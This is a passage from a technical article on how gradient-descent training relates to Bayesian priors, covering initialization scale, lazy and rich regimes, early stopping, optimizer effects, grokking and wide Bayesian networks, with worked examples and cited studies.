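For x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the earlier linear-model example, the condition is 2α²(sinh ν + 2 sinh 2ν) = 2. If α is large, ν is small and sinh(νxᵢ) is nearly νxᵢ, so the coefficients are nearly proportional to the inputs. The solution is then close to (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. With α = 0.1, ν is 2.28 and the solution is about (0.10, 0.95). As α approaches zero, ν grows without limit, the coefficient on the larger input dominates, and the solution approaches (0, 1), which uses only the second input.

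The two regimes differ in how much the weights change during training. The laziness criterion for this example is C = 0.2/α². With α = 10, C is 0.002, and u₂ grows only from 10 to 10.02 to fit the data. With α = 0.1, C is 20, and u₂ grows from 0.1 to 0.98.

To find the penalty that this solution minimizes, look for a function Q(β) that is smallest at the trained β among all the fits. At such a minimum, the gradient of Q must be a multiple of x, since any other direction would leave room to lower Q without spoiling the fit. Inverting the formula for βᵢ gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = νxᵢ, so a function whose derivative with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) meets the condition. Integrating gives

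Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Q is strictly convex, so exactly one of the fits minimizes it. For large α, Q is approximately Σβᵢ²/(4α²), which is proportional to the squared length of β. For small α, it is approximately proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, which favours fits in which many βᵢ are zero.

As α shrinks, Q approaches a sum of absolute values slowly. Once a coefficient is much larger than α², making it ten times larger raises the derivative of Q by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the value of α, whereas the derivative of a sum of absolute values would stay constant. The derivative of Q grows only as 2 log(1/α), so α must be extremely small before the 2.3 becomes negligible by comparison. If the input is x = (1, 1.1) and the target is 1.1, the sparse fit is again (0, 1), but training from α = 0.1 gives (0.42, 0.62). The first coefficient falls to 0.01 only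 when α is about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that approximating the sum of absolute values can require exponentially small α, while a moderately large α is enough to approximate the squared length.

Which limit is better depends on the true function. If only a small number k of the d coefficients are nonzero, the sparse limit needs a number of examples proportional to k log d, and the lazy limit needs a number proportional to d. Training also takes longer with a small α, because zero is a saddle point and weights that start near it are slow to leave. Woodworth and colleagues therefore expect the best results from the largest α that still generalizes. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initializations were right at the edge of the lazy regime.

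### The same weights with a Gaussian prior

Now give each uᵢ and vᵢ an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation α. The negative log prior is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)/(2α²) plus a constant. For a given βᵢ, the smallest possible value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² is |βᵢ|, which requires one of the two weights to be zero. The posterior mode over the weights therefore minimizes

(y − β·x)²/(2s²) + Σ|βᵢ|/(2α²),

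where s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. As s goes to zero, the mode becomes the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is (0, 1) for every α. With noise, the mode in the example is (0, 1 − s²/(8α²)), or (0, 0) if that would make the second coefficient negative.

| α | Trained from α | Posterior mode, no noise | Posterior mode, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.000) |
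| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.999) |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.875) |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Changing the prior variance changes only how strongly the prior favors a small sum of absolute values, with a narrower prior pulling the coefficients further toward zero. Changing the initialization scale changes which quantity is kept small, from the squared length to the sum of absolute values. The strength of this preference has no effect, because training continues until the model fits the data exactly, and multiplying Q by a constant would not change which exact fit is best.

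The posterior mean depends on α, unlike the noiseless mode. Under the Gaussian prior, each coefficient is distributed as 2α² times the product of two independent standard normal variables. Conditioned on an exact fit, the posterior mean approaches (0, 1) as α shrinks and about (0.83, 0.58) as α grows. Training from a large α gives (0.4, 0.8) instead, so using the posterior mean does not make the Bayesian solution agree with the trained one.

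In models that are linear in their weights, training finds the fit nearest to the starting weights, but it does not do so here. For α = 0.1, the nearest fit in terms of u and v has coefficients (0.03, 0.99), while training gives (0.10, 0.95). Woodworth and colleagues prove that the penalty training minimizes differs in general from the penalty based on distance. The distance penalty approaches the sum of absolute values much faster as α shrinks.

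The training result and the prior's mode differ more when the two coefficients have different scales. Suppose the weights of the first coefficient start at 2α and those of the second at α. For large α, training then gives (1, 0.5) instead of the (0.4, 0.8) it gives with equal starting scales, but as α approaches zero it gives (0, 1) in both cases. With Gaussian priors of standard deviation 2α and α, the noiseless mode is (2, 0) for every α, whereas with equal standard deviations it is (0, 1).

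### Depth and the balance between layers

A deeper version of the model has coefficients uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D, where D is the number of layers. Woodworth and colleagues show that training on squared error still minimizes the squared length of the coefficients at large α and the sum of their absolute values at small α. When D is 3 or more, α no longer has to be exponentially small to get close to the sparse limit. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, however, the penalty changes with depth, because the mode minimizes Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D).

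The two preferences can lead to different fits. With three coefficients, both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.45, 0.45) fit the examples x = (0, 1, −1) with target 0 and x = (0.9, 1, 1) with target 0.9. The second has the smaller sum of absolute values, 0.9 against 1, so a three-layer model trained from very small weights approaches it. The Gaussian prior with D = 3 favors the first, because its sum of |βᵢ|^(2/3) is smaller, 1 against 1.17.

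The relative scale of the layers also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) replaces each square in the two-layer model with a product of separate weights from two layers. If the weights start at a in one layer and b in the other, the formula for βᵢ keeps its form, with a² + b² in place of 2α². Starting both layers at 0.1 gives the nearly sparse solution (0.10, 0.95). Starting them at 10 and 0.001 leaves the product ab at 0.01 but raises a² + b² to about 100, so training is lazy and ends at (0.40, 0.80).

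If two independent weights have zero-mean Gaussian priors with standard deviations a and b, the distribution of their product depends only on ab. Standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.1 therefore induce the same prior over functions as 10 and 0.001, and exact Bayesian inference makes the same predictions with both.

In nonlinear networks, it also matters which layer has the larger weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analyse a linear network with a single hidden unit, which has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a. Gradient descent with very small steps conserves

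δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖²,

where η_w and η_a are the learning rates of the two layers. When δ is large and positive, the first layer learns faster, and when it is large and negative, the last layer does. In linear networks, learning features quickly requires δ near zero, which agrees with the result of Azulay and colleagues.

In ReLU networks, a positive δ can speed up feature learning if the overall scale is small. The incoming weights then change direction quickly and alter which inputs activate each unit, although the weights as a whole move very little. This combination gave the lowest test loss when Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network on data from a narrow teacher. Since δ includes the learning rates, raising the learning rate of the first layer works much like enlarging the outgoing weights. Changing a learning rate cannot substitute for changing a prior variance in this way,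 because Bayes' rule contains no learning rates.

### Loss function, training time and step size

Everything so far assumed squared error, which a network can drive to zero with finite weights. Classification losses such as cross-entropy approach zero only as the outputs grow without limit. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies the same models with the loss exp(−yf), where the label y is 1 or −1.

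For the example x = (1, 2) with label 1, the formula βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ) still holds, but ν now grows throughout training. The ratio β₁/β₂ = 1/(2 cosh ν) starts near 0.5, the direction of the lazy solution, and tends to zero, the direction of the sparse one. The limiting direction therefore does not depend on the initialization scale. In this example, a very weak Gaussian prior also selects that direction.

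No real run lasts long enough for this unless α is small. The ratio β₁/β₂ reaches 0.05 when the loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with α = 0.1, and about 10⁻³⁵⁴ with α = 1. Moroshko and colleagues prove that for large α a model with D layers remains lazy until the loss falls to exp(−α^D), up to constants in the exponent. In their simulations at moderate scales and realistic losses, neither limit described the solution well. Training time therefore helps determine the form of the preference, although it does not appear in Bayes' rule.

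Step size matters even for squared error. The exact solution relies on the product uᵢvᵢ staying equal to α² throughout training, which it does because uᵢ grows by the same factor by which vᵢ shrinks. With a finite step η, uᵢ is multiplied by 1 + 2ηxᵢr and vᵢ by 1 − 2ηxᵢr, so each step multiplies their product by 1 − (2ηxᵢr)². The product therefore shrinks more for larger inputs.

In the example with α = 0.1, training with η = 0.05 ends at (0.11, 0.94) instead of (0.10, 0.95). The products uᵢvᵢ fall from 0.010 to about 0.008 for the first coefficient and 0.004 for the second, as if the second pair of weights had started from a smaller scale.

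Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove a version of this for any number of layers. Gradient descent with finite steps converges to the minimum of the same kind of penalty as in the limit of small steps, but with a modified initialization in place of the actual one. The modification depends on the step sizes and the whole path of the weights, and its size is at most proportional to the largest step. Their analysis extends to SGD. Because the path of the weights depends on the training data, the modified penalty is no longer fixed before the data arrive.

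### When a fixed penalty exists

In the limit of small steps, the penalty Q depends on the model and on α but not on the training examples. We could therefore define a prior over the coefficients proportional to exp(−Q(β)), and for every dataset, the trained solution would be the posterior mode under noiseless labels. Whether other models have such a penalty depends on how their weights determine their coefficients.

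Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a sufficient condition for training to minimize a penalty that is the same for every dataset. The condition is that the parametrization is commuting, which means that moving the weights along the gradient of one coefficient for a set time, and then along the gradient of another for a set time, leads to the same end point if the two moves are swapped. Li and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a commuting parametrization has a convex penalty that depends only on the parametrization and the starting weights. If training with very small steps converges to an exact fit, it selects the fit with the smallest penalty.

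The model with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² is commuting because each coefficient has its own weights, so moving one does not affect the others. A model whose coefficients share weights may not be commuting. Suppose two weights (a, b) determine the coefficients a² and ab, as in a factorized matrix. Moving along the gradient of a² only stretches a, while moving along the gradient of ab mixes a and b. Starting from (1, 0), doubling a and then mixing for one unit of time gives (3.09, 2.35), but doing the same steps in the opposite order gives (3.09, 1.18).

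The order in which the data change the coefficients can therefore affect where training ends. Li and colleagues use this to prove that training a general matrix factorization is not equivalent to mirror descent, the family of methods they use to derive their penalties.

A model can have a fixed penalty without being equivalent to mirror descent, however. Azulay and colleagues find one for a linear network with a single hidden unit by changing the speed at which training moves along its path, which does not alter the end point. When the two layers are balanced, the penalty is

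‖β‖^(3/2) − (3/2) β₀·β/√‖β₀‖,

where β₀ is the starting value of β. The second term favours the starting direction and vanishes as β₀ shrinks. From very small weights, the network therefore approaches the fit with the smallest length, which for x = (1, 2) and y = 2 is (0.4, 0.8). Small starting weights thus lead to a sparse solution in one linear model and to the smallest squared length in another.

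### When no fixed penalty exists

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a matrix completion problem to rule out a large class of penalties. The matrix is 2 by 2, with off-diagonal entries of 1, a lower-right entry of 0, and an unknown upper-left entry t. The model is a product of two or more matrices that start near zero. Any norm of the completed matrix is large when t is large, so minimizing a norm keeps t bounded. A Gaussian prior on the entries of two factors has its noiseless mode at t = 0, because the corresponding penalty is the sum of the singular values.

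Razin and Cohen prove that, with probability at least one half over the random initialization, training drives every norm toward infinity as the loss falls. An exact fit has determinant −1, but gradient descent with very small steps and balanced layers cannot change the determinant's sign. If the determinant starts positive, the product of t and the lower-right entry must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the lower-right entry tends to 0 and the off-diagonal entries tend to 1, t must grow without limit. The matrix also approaches rank one. They suggest that minimizing rank describes gradient descent's preference better than minimizing any norm.

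No useful penalty exists for a single ReLU unit. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study the model f(x) = ReLU(w·x) with three weights that start at zero. The training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples require w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third requires only that γ(w₂ + w₃) ≤ 0, so w₃ can be any number up to 1 for every positive γ. The set of exact fits is therefore the same for all such γ.

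Training still ends at different fits. The final w₃ is about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5. At first the unit is active on the last example, and the error on that example pushes w₃ down. As w₂ falls, the unit switches off for that example and w₃ stops changing. The value of γ affects how far w₃ has moved by then.

A penalty that depends only on the weights would have to be equally small at all of these end points, since the same weights fit the data in each case. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to prove that any such penalty is constant, except possibly at zero. A noiseless Bayesian posterior is identical for all positive γ, because Bayes' rule preserves the prior odds between weights that fit equally well. So neither the starting distribution nor any other distribution over the weights fixed in advance can act as a prior here.

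The failure is small. The shortest exact fit is (5, −1, 0), and w₃ = −0.21 makes the weight vector less than 0.1% longer. Vardi and Shamir prove that if training a single ReLU unit from zero converges to an exact fit, the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits. A small Gaussian penalty therefore approximately describes this unit. If the activation is strictly increasing, an exact penalty exists, because training then selects the fit closest to the starting weights.

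Adding a trainable outgoing weight to the ReLU unit does not restore a useful penalty. The only preference a function of the weights can then express is for balance between the layers, which does not favor small weights or sparsity. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for approximate penalties, or for penalties that depend on the data in a simple way. Without the restriction to simple forms, one could always choose a data-dependent penalty that is 0 at the trained weights and 1 everywhere else, which would explain nothing.

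## How training forgets its initialization

The influence of the starting weights depends on the number of training examples, when training stops, and the learning rate, batch size, optimizer and weight decay. If the starting weights acted as a prior, their influence would fade only as the number of examples grows.

### Early stopping

A short training run ends near its starting point, so early stopping resembles a prior centred there. For a single weight with loss ½h(w − w\*)², training with very small steps for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) leaves a fraction exp(−ht) of the initial gap to the optimum w\*. Training to convergence with an added penalty (w − w₀)²/(2t) on the distance from the starting weight w₀ leaves a fraction 1/(1 + ht). If the loss is the mean negative log-likelihood over n examples, this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and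 variance t/n.

At ht = 0.1, the fractions are 0.905 for early stopping and 0.909 for the prior. They are 0.37 and 0.50 at ht = 1, and 0.00005 and 0.09 at ht = 10. Early stopping therefore behaves like the prior in flat directions but follows the data much more closely in curved ones.

An exact match requires a penalty of strength h/(exp(ht) − 1) instead of 1/t. At t = 1 this strength is 0.95 for h = 0.1, 0.58 for h = 1 and 0.0005 for h = 10. Rudoler and colleagues use a version for finite steps, which they credit to Ali and colleagues (2019). In linear regression the curvature h depends on the training inputs but not the targets, so the penalty is not strictly fixed before the data are seen.

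The prior's variance t/n also depends on the training recipe. With batch size B and learning rate η, a run of E passes through the data lasts t = ηEn/B, so the variance is ηE/B. This is independent of n, as a fixed prior's variance must be, but it doubles if the batch size is halved.

Researchers have recently disagreed about whether this reading extends to nonlinear networks. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tuned the starting weights of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on thousands of artificial languages sampled from the prior of a Bayesian model. The network then learned each new language in 6 to 15 passes through a small set of example strings. They argued that the tuning had transferred the Bayesian prior to the network.

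Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that the tuning changes only where the search starts, and that a single starting point is not a distribution over hypotheses. They also reject the defence that the starting point and early stopping together form a prior. The supporting theory covers linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and nothing guarantees that the prior it implies would match the original Bayesian model's. It is also unclear how a number of training passes chosen in advance could balance the fit against the distance from the start.

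To test the claim, Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes on 56 languages. The training loss fell, but the loss on a million test strings rose, most clearly when few of those strings had appeared in training. They contrast this with Bayesian learners, which normally resist overfitting however long they run.

A defender could reply that a longer run has a wider prior and so should overfit more. In the quadratic case, a fixed number of passes does set a balance between fitting the data and staying near the initialization. But the reply doesn't apply to a second test, which used the original short training. In one language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 of each, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule for every length.

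### Varying the starting scale

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the scale of the initial weights affects a trained image classifier. They used a 9-layer residual network with batch normalization and 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They drew each layer's initial weights from a Gaussian with variance α² divided by the layer's number of inputs. They trained one network for each combination of 25 values of α from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, or 6,250 networks in total.

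Each run made 300 passes through the data without augmentation, and the learning rate fell gradually from 0.001. Das and colleagues kept the weights with the lowest validation loss and averaged test accuracy over the seeds. They measure memory by the spread, the gap between the best and worst average accuracies as α varies.

With a batch size of 128, plain SGD reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every initialization scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at α = 0.1 to 58.6% at α = 2.5. The spread in test accuracy across scales was 26.5 percentage points for SGD, compared with 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay, so decay cannot explain the difference between the optimizers. At a batch size of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD, 10.9 for SGD with momentum and 1.6 for Adam.

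Longer training did not help SGD. After 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.001, the spread at batch size 128 was still about 26 points. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 reduced it to 8.1 points, and a learning rate of 0.01 with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.01 reduced it to 0.3 points.

Das and colleagues also tested a standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, λ = 0.0005, data augmentation and 200 passes. It reached 94.2% accuracy from both α = 0.1 and α = 2.5, the only scales they tried with it. At batch size 16 the same recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first pass.

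Deeper networks did not show a larger spread. At a batch size of 128, the spread was 24.2 points for 56 layers and 20.4 for 110. But these networks often failed to fit the training data when they started from large weights, so some of their dependence on α reflects optimization difficulty rather than a choice between solutions that fit equally well.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues analyse the product network f = ab to explain these differences. Gradient descent with very small steps conserves the imbalance D = a² − b². If training ends at ab = 1, the squared length of the weights is √(D² + 4). Starting from (a, b) = (1, 6) gives D = −35 and a final squared length of 35.1, compared with 2 for the balanced solution (1, 1).

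An L2 penalty shrinks D by a factor of exp(−2ληK) over K steps, so its effect depends on ληK. Gradient descent with finite steps shrinks D even without a penalty, because each step multiplies D by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Once the network fits the data, g consists only of minibatch noise, and g² is inversely proportional to the batch size B. The effect of noise therefore grows with η²K/B.

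Adam changes D faster because it rescales the steps of a and b differently. The change in D per step is proportional to η instead of η², which gives a third clock, ηK. This calculation does not determine the direction of the change. In a simulation from (1, 6), full-batch Adam moved D only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished, while Adam with minibatch noise brought D close to zero.

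The clocks explain why training SGD for longer had so little effect. At batch size 128 and η = 0.001, the noise clock reaches only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. We can also check the decay clock using the sweep over learning rates and L2 penalties at the same batch size. Like Das and colleagues, we ignore the gradual fall of the learning rate when calculating the values of ληK below.

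| η | λ | ληK | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The two settings with ληK = 0.94 leave nearly the same spread, although their learning rates differ by a factor of 10. The tuned recipe has a ληK of about 3, and momentum makes its steps roughly ten times more effective. Together these are enough to remove the influence of the starting scale.

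The noise clock is a less reliable common unit. With η = 0.01 and no penalty at batch size 16, it also reaches 4.7, but the spread is still 9.7 points. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organize the experiments, not as a theorem about residual networks.

All these runs used the same number of training images, and the spread ranged from 26.5 points to zero. If the starting distribution were the prior, changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the number of passes could not have this effect.

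### What the rescaling changes

Batch normalization cancels the scale of the convolutional weights, so every starting scale α gives these layers the same prior over functions. If only these layers were rescaled, exact inference would give the same predictions for every α.

The output layer is an exception because no normalization follows it, and Das and colleagues rescaled its weights too. These weights contribute 25 times as much to the log-odds at α = 2.5 as at α = 0.1. Without biases, this would change the untrained network's confidence but not its predicted class. However, the output biases keep a standard deviation of 0.2 at every α, so when α is small they may outweigh the weights' contribution, and an untrained network would then assign most images to the same class.

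The spread could therefore come from either the normalized layers or the output layer. In the normalized layers, the starting weights are 25 times larger at α = 2.5 than at α = 0.1, so the effective learning rate starts 625 times lower. At a batch size of 128, SGD needed at least seven times as many passes to fit the data from α = 2.5 as from α = 0.1. Larger starting weights in the output layer can also push training toward the lazy regime. A sweep that rescaled only the output layer would separate these explanations.

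Varying α is also a weak test of whether training preserves a preference for simple functions. Das and colleagues conclude that the preference that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the functions that random networks tend to compute. But α barely affects which classifiers random networks tend to compute, so a training recipe could remove the effect of α and still keep the architecture's preference among functions.

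Equal accuracy also does not show that training has erased all information about the starting weights. Two networks can both reach 94.2% and make different mistakes. Das and colleagues cite research that found traces of the random seed in language models after training.

### Delayed generalization

Weight decay can also replace the solution a network first finds. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new examples for thousands of steps, and then its test accuracy rises sharply. Several theories describe this as a move from the lazy regime to the rich one.

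Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, quantify how networks trained on squared error with an L2 penalty forget their initialization. They assume that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^D, as in a ReLU network with D layers and no biases. Weight decay then shrinks the output at a rate of Dλ, while fitting the data moves it toward the target at a rate μ, an eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel that measures how easily training can change the output in a given direction.

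While the kernel stays fixed, these two effects balance when a fraction

Dλ/(μ + Dλ)

of the target remains unfitted. For D = 2 and λ = 0.001, this is 0.2% in a direction with μ = 1 and 17% in a direction with μ = 0.01. The network can already classify every training example correctly, but the remaining error is largest in the directions that its current features represent worst.

This error continues to change the features. For a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues simplify the process to one direction with target y and output f:

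dμ/dt = q(y − f) − 2λμ,

where q measures how strongly the remaining error increases μ. They assume that q is positive and roughly constant. After the initial fit, the remaining error y − f is 2λy/(μ + 2λ), so both terms are proportional to λ. The features then change over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is the decay clock again. The test predictions become correct once μ has grown enough.

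For example, suppose qy = 1 and μ must grow from 0.1 to 0.5. This takes about 70 units of time when λ = 0.001 and about 700 when λ = 0.0001. If λ is above 0.75, μ never reaches 0.5 because decay offsets its growth. Decay can therefore prevent generalization if it is too strong, or too weak for the length of the run.

Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 23, using an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and decay strengths. Each network trained for 24,000 steps. At small values of ηλ, the networks only memorized answers, while at intermediate values they generalized after a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). With much stronger decay, they did not fit the training data. A smaller grid of one-block Transformers gave similar results, although normalization and attention violate the theory's assumption about scaling.

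The timing alone does not show that the features changed. Pracher and colleagues cite proofs that linear models with a fixed kernel can also generalize late, with the same dependence on 1/(ηλ). They therefore examined the kernel of a network that learned addition modulo 97. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the kernel developed periodic patterns suited to the task, and training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. The comparison with the grid is less strict, because they fitted the theory's boundary curves to the observed ones.

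In this account, training time determines whether the initial weights or weight decay has more influence on the solution. For about the first 1/(ηλ) steps, the network uses features close to its initial ones. After that, it uses features that developed under weight decay. The strength of a Gaussian prior would affect which solution is most probable, but it would not introduce such a delay.

### When noise and weight decay disagree

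A training procedure can forget its starting point and still not end at the solution that weight decay prefers. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a network that learns to copy its input. With one input, its output is (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)x, and the training targets are x plus random noise. The best function is f(x) = x, which the network computes whenever (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂) = 1. Of these solutions, weight decay favours w₁ = w₂ = 0.

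Even without decay, SGD favors some of these solutions over others. To a first approximation, SGD with step size η descends the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. The first layer multiplies its input by m = 1 + w₁, and at a perfect solution the second layer multiplies by 1/m. The added term is then proportional to m² + 1/m², which is smallest at m = 1 and m = −1. In simulations, SGD first reached a perfect solution and then drifted slowly to one of these two points, and the starting weights determined only which one.

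With several inputs, the noise can be stronger for some outputs than for others. If the noise variance in one direction is v times the average, the added term is proportional to m² + v/m², which is smallest at m = v^(1/4). A direction with four times the average noise variance therefore has m = 1.41, whereas the zero-weight solution would have m = 1 in every direction.

Weight decay brings m closer to 1 but not all the way. With 16 inputs, η = 0.005 and a batch size of 16, Arditi and colleagues' formula gives m = 1.31 for λ = 0.01 and 1.11 for λ = 0.1. In experiments with 16 inputs, the trained weights closely matched the formula's predictions both with and without decay.

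With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, by contrast, the posterior mode would approach w = 0 given enough data, however the noise is distributed, because all these solutions fit equally well. If we set λ = 1/(nσ²) to keep the prior fixed, the penalty shrinks as n grows, but the effect of gradient noise depends on η/B and does not shrink. More data would therefore strengthen the effect of gradient noise relative to that of the prior.

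SGD's preference also depends on how we parameterize the weights. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, SGD drove the products to zero without weight decay, although the network could represent the same functions as before. Their theory covers small linear networks trained on fresh data at a constant learning rate. Its predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the noise varied along different directions.

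### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

Many parts of training influence the solution, and Rudoler and colleagues measure their combined effect by comparing gradients. At a minimum of the loss L plus an unknown penalty R, the gradients of L and R cancel. So after training, they calculate the remaining loss gradient and look for the penalty in a chosen family whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

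They first applied the method to early stopping in a linear regression with 10 weights. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 distinct entries, but one run provides only 10 equations, one for each weight. Combining runs on ten different datasets recovered the matrix. From a single run, they fitted a penalty with a separate strength for each weight. This penalty differed from the theoretical matrix, but fully minimizing the penalized loss still reproduced the early-stopped weights.

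Success on a single run is weak evidence for a penalty, because the fit has as many unknown strengths as equations. For example, if a weight equals 2 and its remaining loss gradient is −0.1, a penalty of strength 0.05 cancels that gradient. Some strength would work for any nonzero weight, whatever process produced it, though some of the strengths might be negative. To act as a prior, a penalty would also have to predict the result of training on other data.

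The method can also use every step of training instead of only the end. Comparing the actual path with the one that infinitely small steps would follow should show the effect of step size. Rudoler and colleagues used this comparison to recover the η/4 coefficient on the squared gradient, the full-batch counterpart of the term that Arditi and colleagues use for SGD.

The results for dropout, which switches off random units during training, were less clear. For digit classifiers, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, the form a zero-mean Gaussian prior would take. In narrow networks the fitted strength rose sharply at high dropout rates, but in all the networks the penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. When they retrained without dropout, using the fitted penalty and the same starting weights, the networks did not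 match the originals' test performance.

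## When Bayesian posteriors of wide networks learn features

The posterior of a network with a Gaussian prior on its weights depends on the network's width and the scaling of its output, but not on the starting weights, the optimizer or the length of training. Width and output scaling determine whether the data can change the hidden features or only the weights that combine them.

### The Gaussian-process limit

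Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and standard scaling,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the activation, wᵢ are the incoming weights of unit i and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. If all weights have independent standard normal priors, the N terms are independent with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian when N is large. The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is the kernel

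K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

an average over random w. The prior over functions is therefore a Gaussian process. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, trace this result to Radford Neal in 1996. Later papers extended it to deep networks, and in 2020 Hron and colleagues showed that the posterior converges to the Gaussian-process posterior too.

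If the training inputs are X and their labels Y have noise variance s², the posterior mean at a new input x is

K(x, X)(K(X, X) + s²I)⁻¹Y.

The labels enter this formula only through Y. The kernel would be the same whether we trained on a set of photographs to separate cats from dogs or to separate indoor from outdoor scenes.

Helias and colleagues explain why the kernel stays fixed when N goes to infinity and the number of examples n is held constant. The prior probability that the hidden layer produces an atypical kernel falls exponentially with N, while the gain from fitting the labels better grows only with n. The first effect therefore dominates, so the hidden weights keep their prior distribution and only the output weights learn.

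### One observation and N units

The simplest case is the product network with N units from the discussion of posterior modes. At the input x = 1, its output is

f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N)/√N under standard scaling, or
f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N)/N under mean-field scaling.

All weights have standard normal priors, and we observe f = 1 without noise.

When we condition on the sum of many independent terms, the distribution of each term changes by an exponential factor. Here each pair (a, w) gets the density

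exp(−(a² + w²)/2 + t·a·w),

up to a constant, with t chosen so that the average product aw has the required value. This is a Gaussian in which a and w both have variance 1/(1 − t²) and the average of aw is t/(1 − t²). Their correlation is t. The hidden kernel is the average of w² over the units, which is 1 under the prior.

Under mean-field scaling the average product must be 1, so t = 1 − t². The solution is t ≈ 0.618, and the kernel becomes 1/(1 − t²) ≈ 1.618. This value does not depend on N, so the features change even in an infinitely wide network.

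Under standard scaling the average product only has to be 1/√N, so t is about 1/√N and the kernel is about 1 + 1/N, or 1.01 for 100 units. This overstates the change, because the exponential factor fixes the output only on average. Conditioning exactly on an output y gives a kernel of 1 + (y² − 1)/N to this order. Observing y = 1 therefore has almost no effect on the kernel, and observing y = 2 raises it to 1.03 for 100 units. The change disappears as N grows.

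Under standard scaling, each pair (a, w) thus keeps almost its prior distribution, yet the network fits the data. Each pair contributes a correlation of order only 1/√N, but the network sums N pairs and divides by √N, so the total is of order 1.

### What it costs to fit the data

The same model shows how improbable the observation was under the prior. The prior probability that the kernel has the value K falls like exp(−N(K − 1 − log K)/2). Given K, the output under mean-field scaling is Gaussian with variance K/N, so its density at 1 falls like exp(−N/(2K)). The total exponent is N times

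(K − 1 − log K)/2 + 1/(2K).

This is smallest when K² = K + 1, which again gives K = 1.618, and the minimum is 0.377. The prior probability of an output near 1 therefore falls like exp(−0.377N), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 100 units and 10⁻¹⁶⁴ for 1,000, up to factors that vary slowly with N. With the kernel fixed at 1, it would fall like exp(−0.5N), so raising the kernel makes the observation much less improbable.

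Under standard scaling, the output variance is K instead of K/N, so the second term loses its factor of N and cannot move K away from 1.

This prior penalty matters when the labels are noisy. If the observation y = 1 has noise variance s² = 0.01, the likelihood favours f = 1 over f = 0 by a factor of e⁵⁰, whatever the width. Under mean-field scaling, the posterior mean of f is about 0.55 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000 units, so the data have almost no effect on a wide enough network. Under standard scaling, the posterior mean stays near 0.99.

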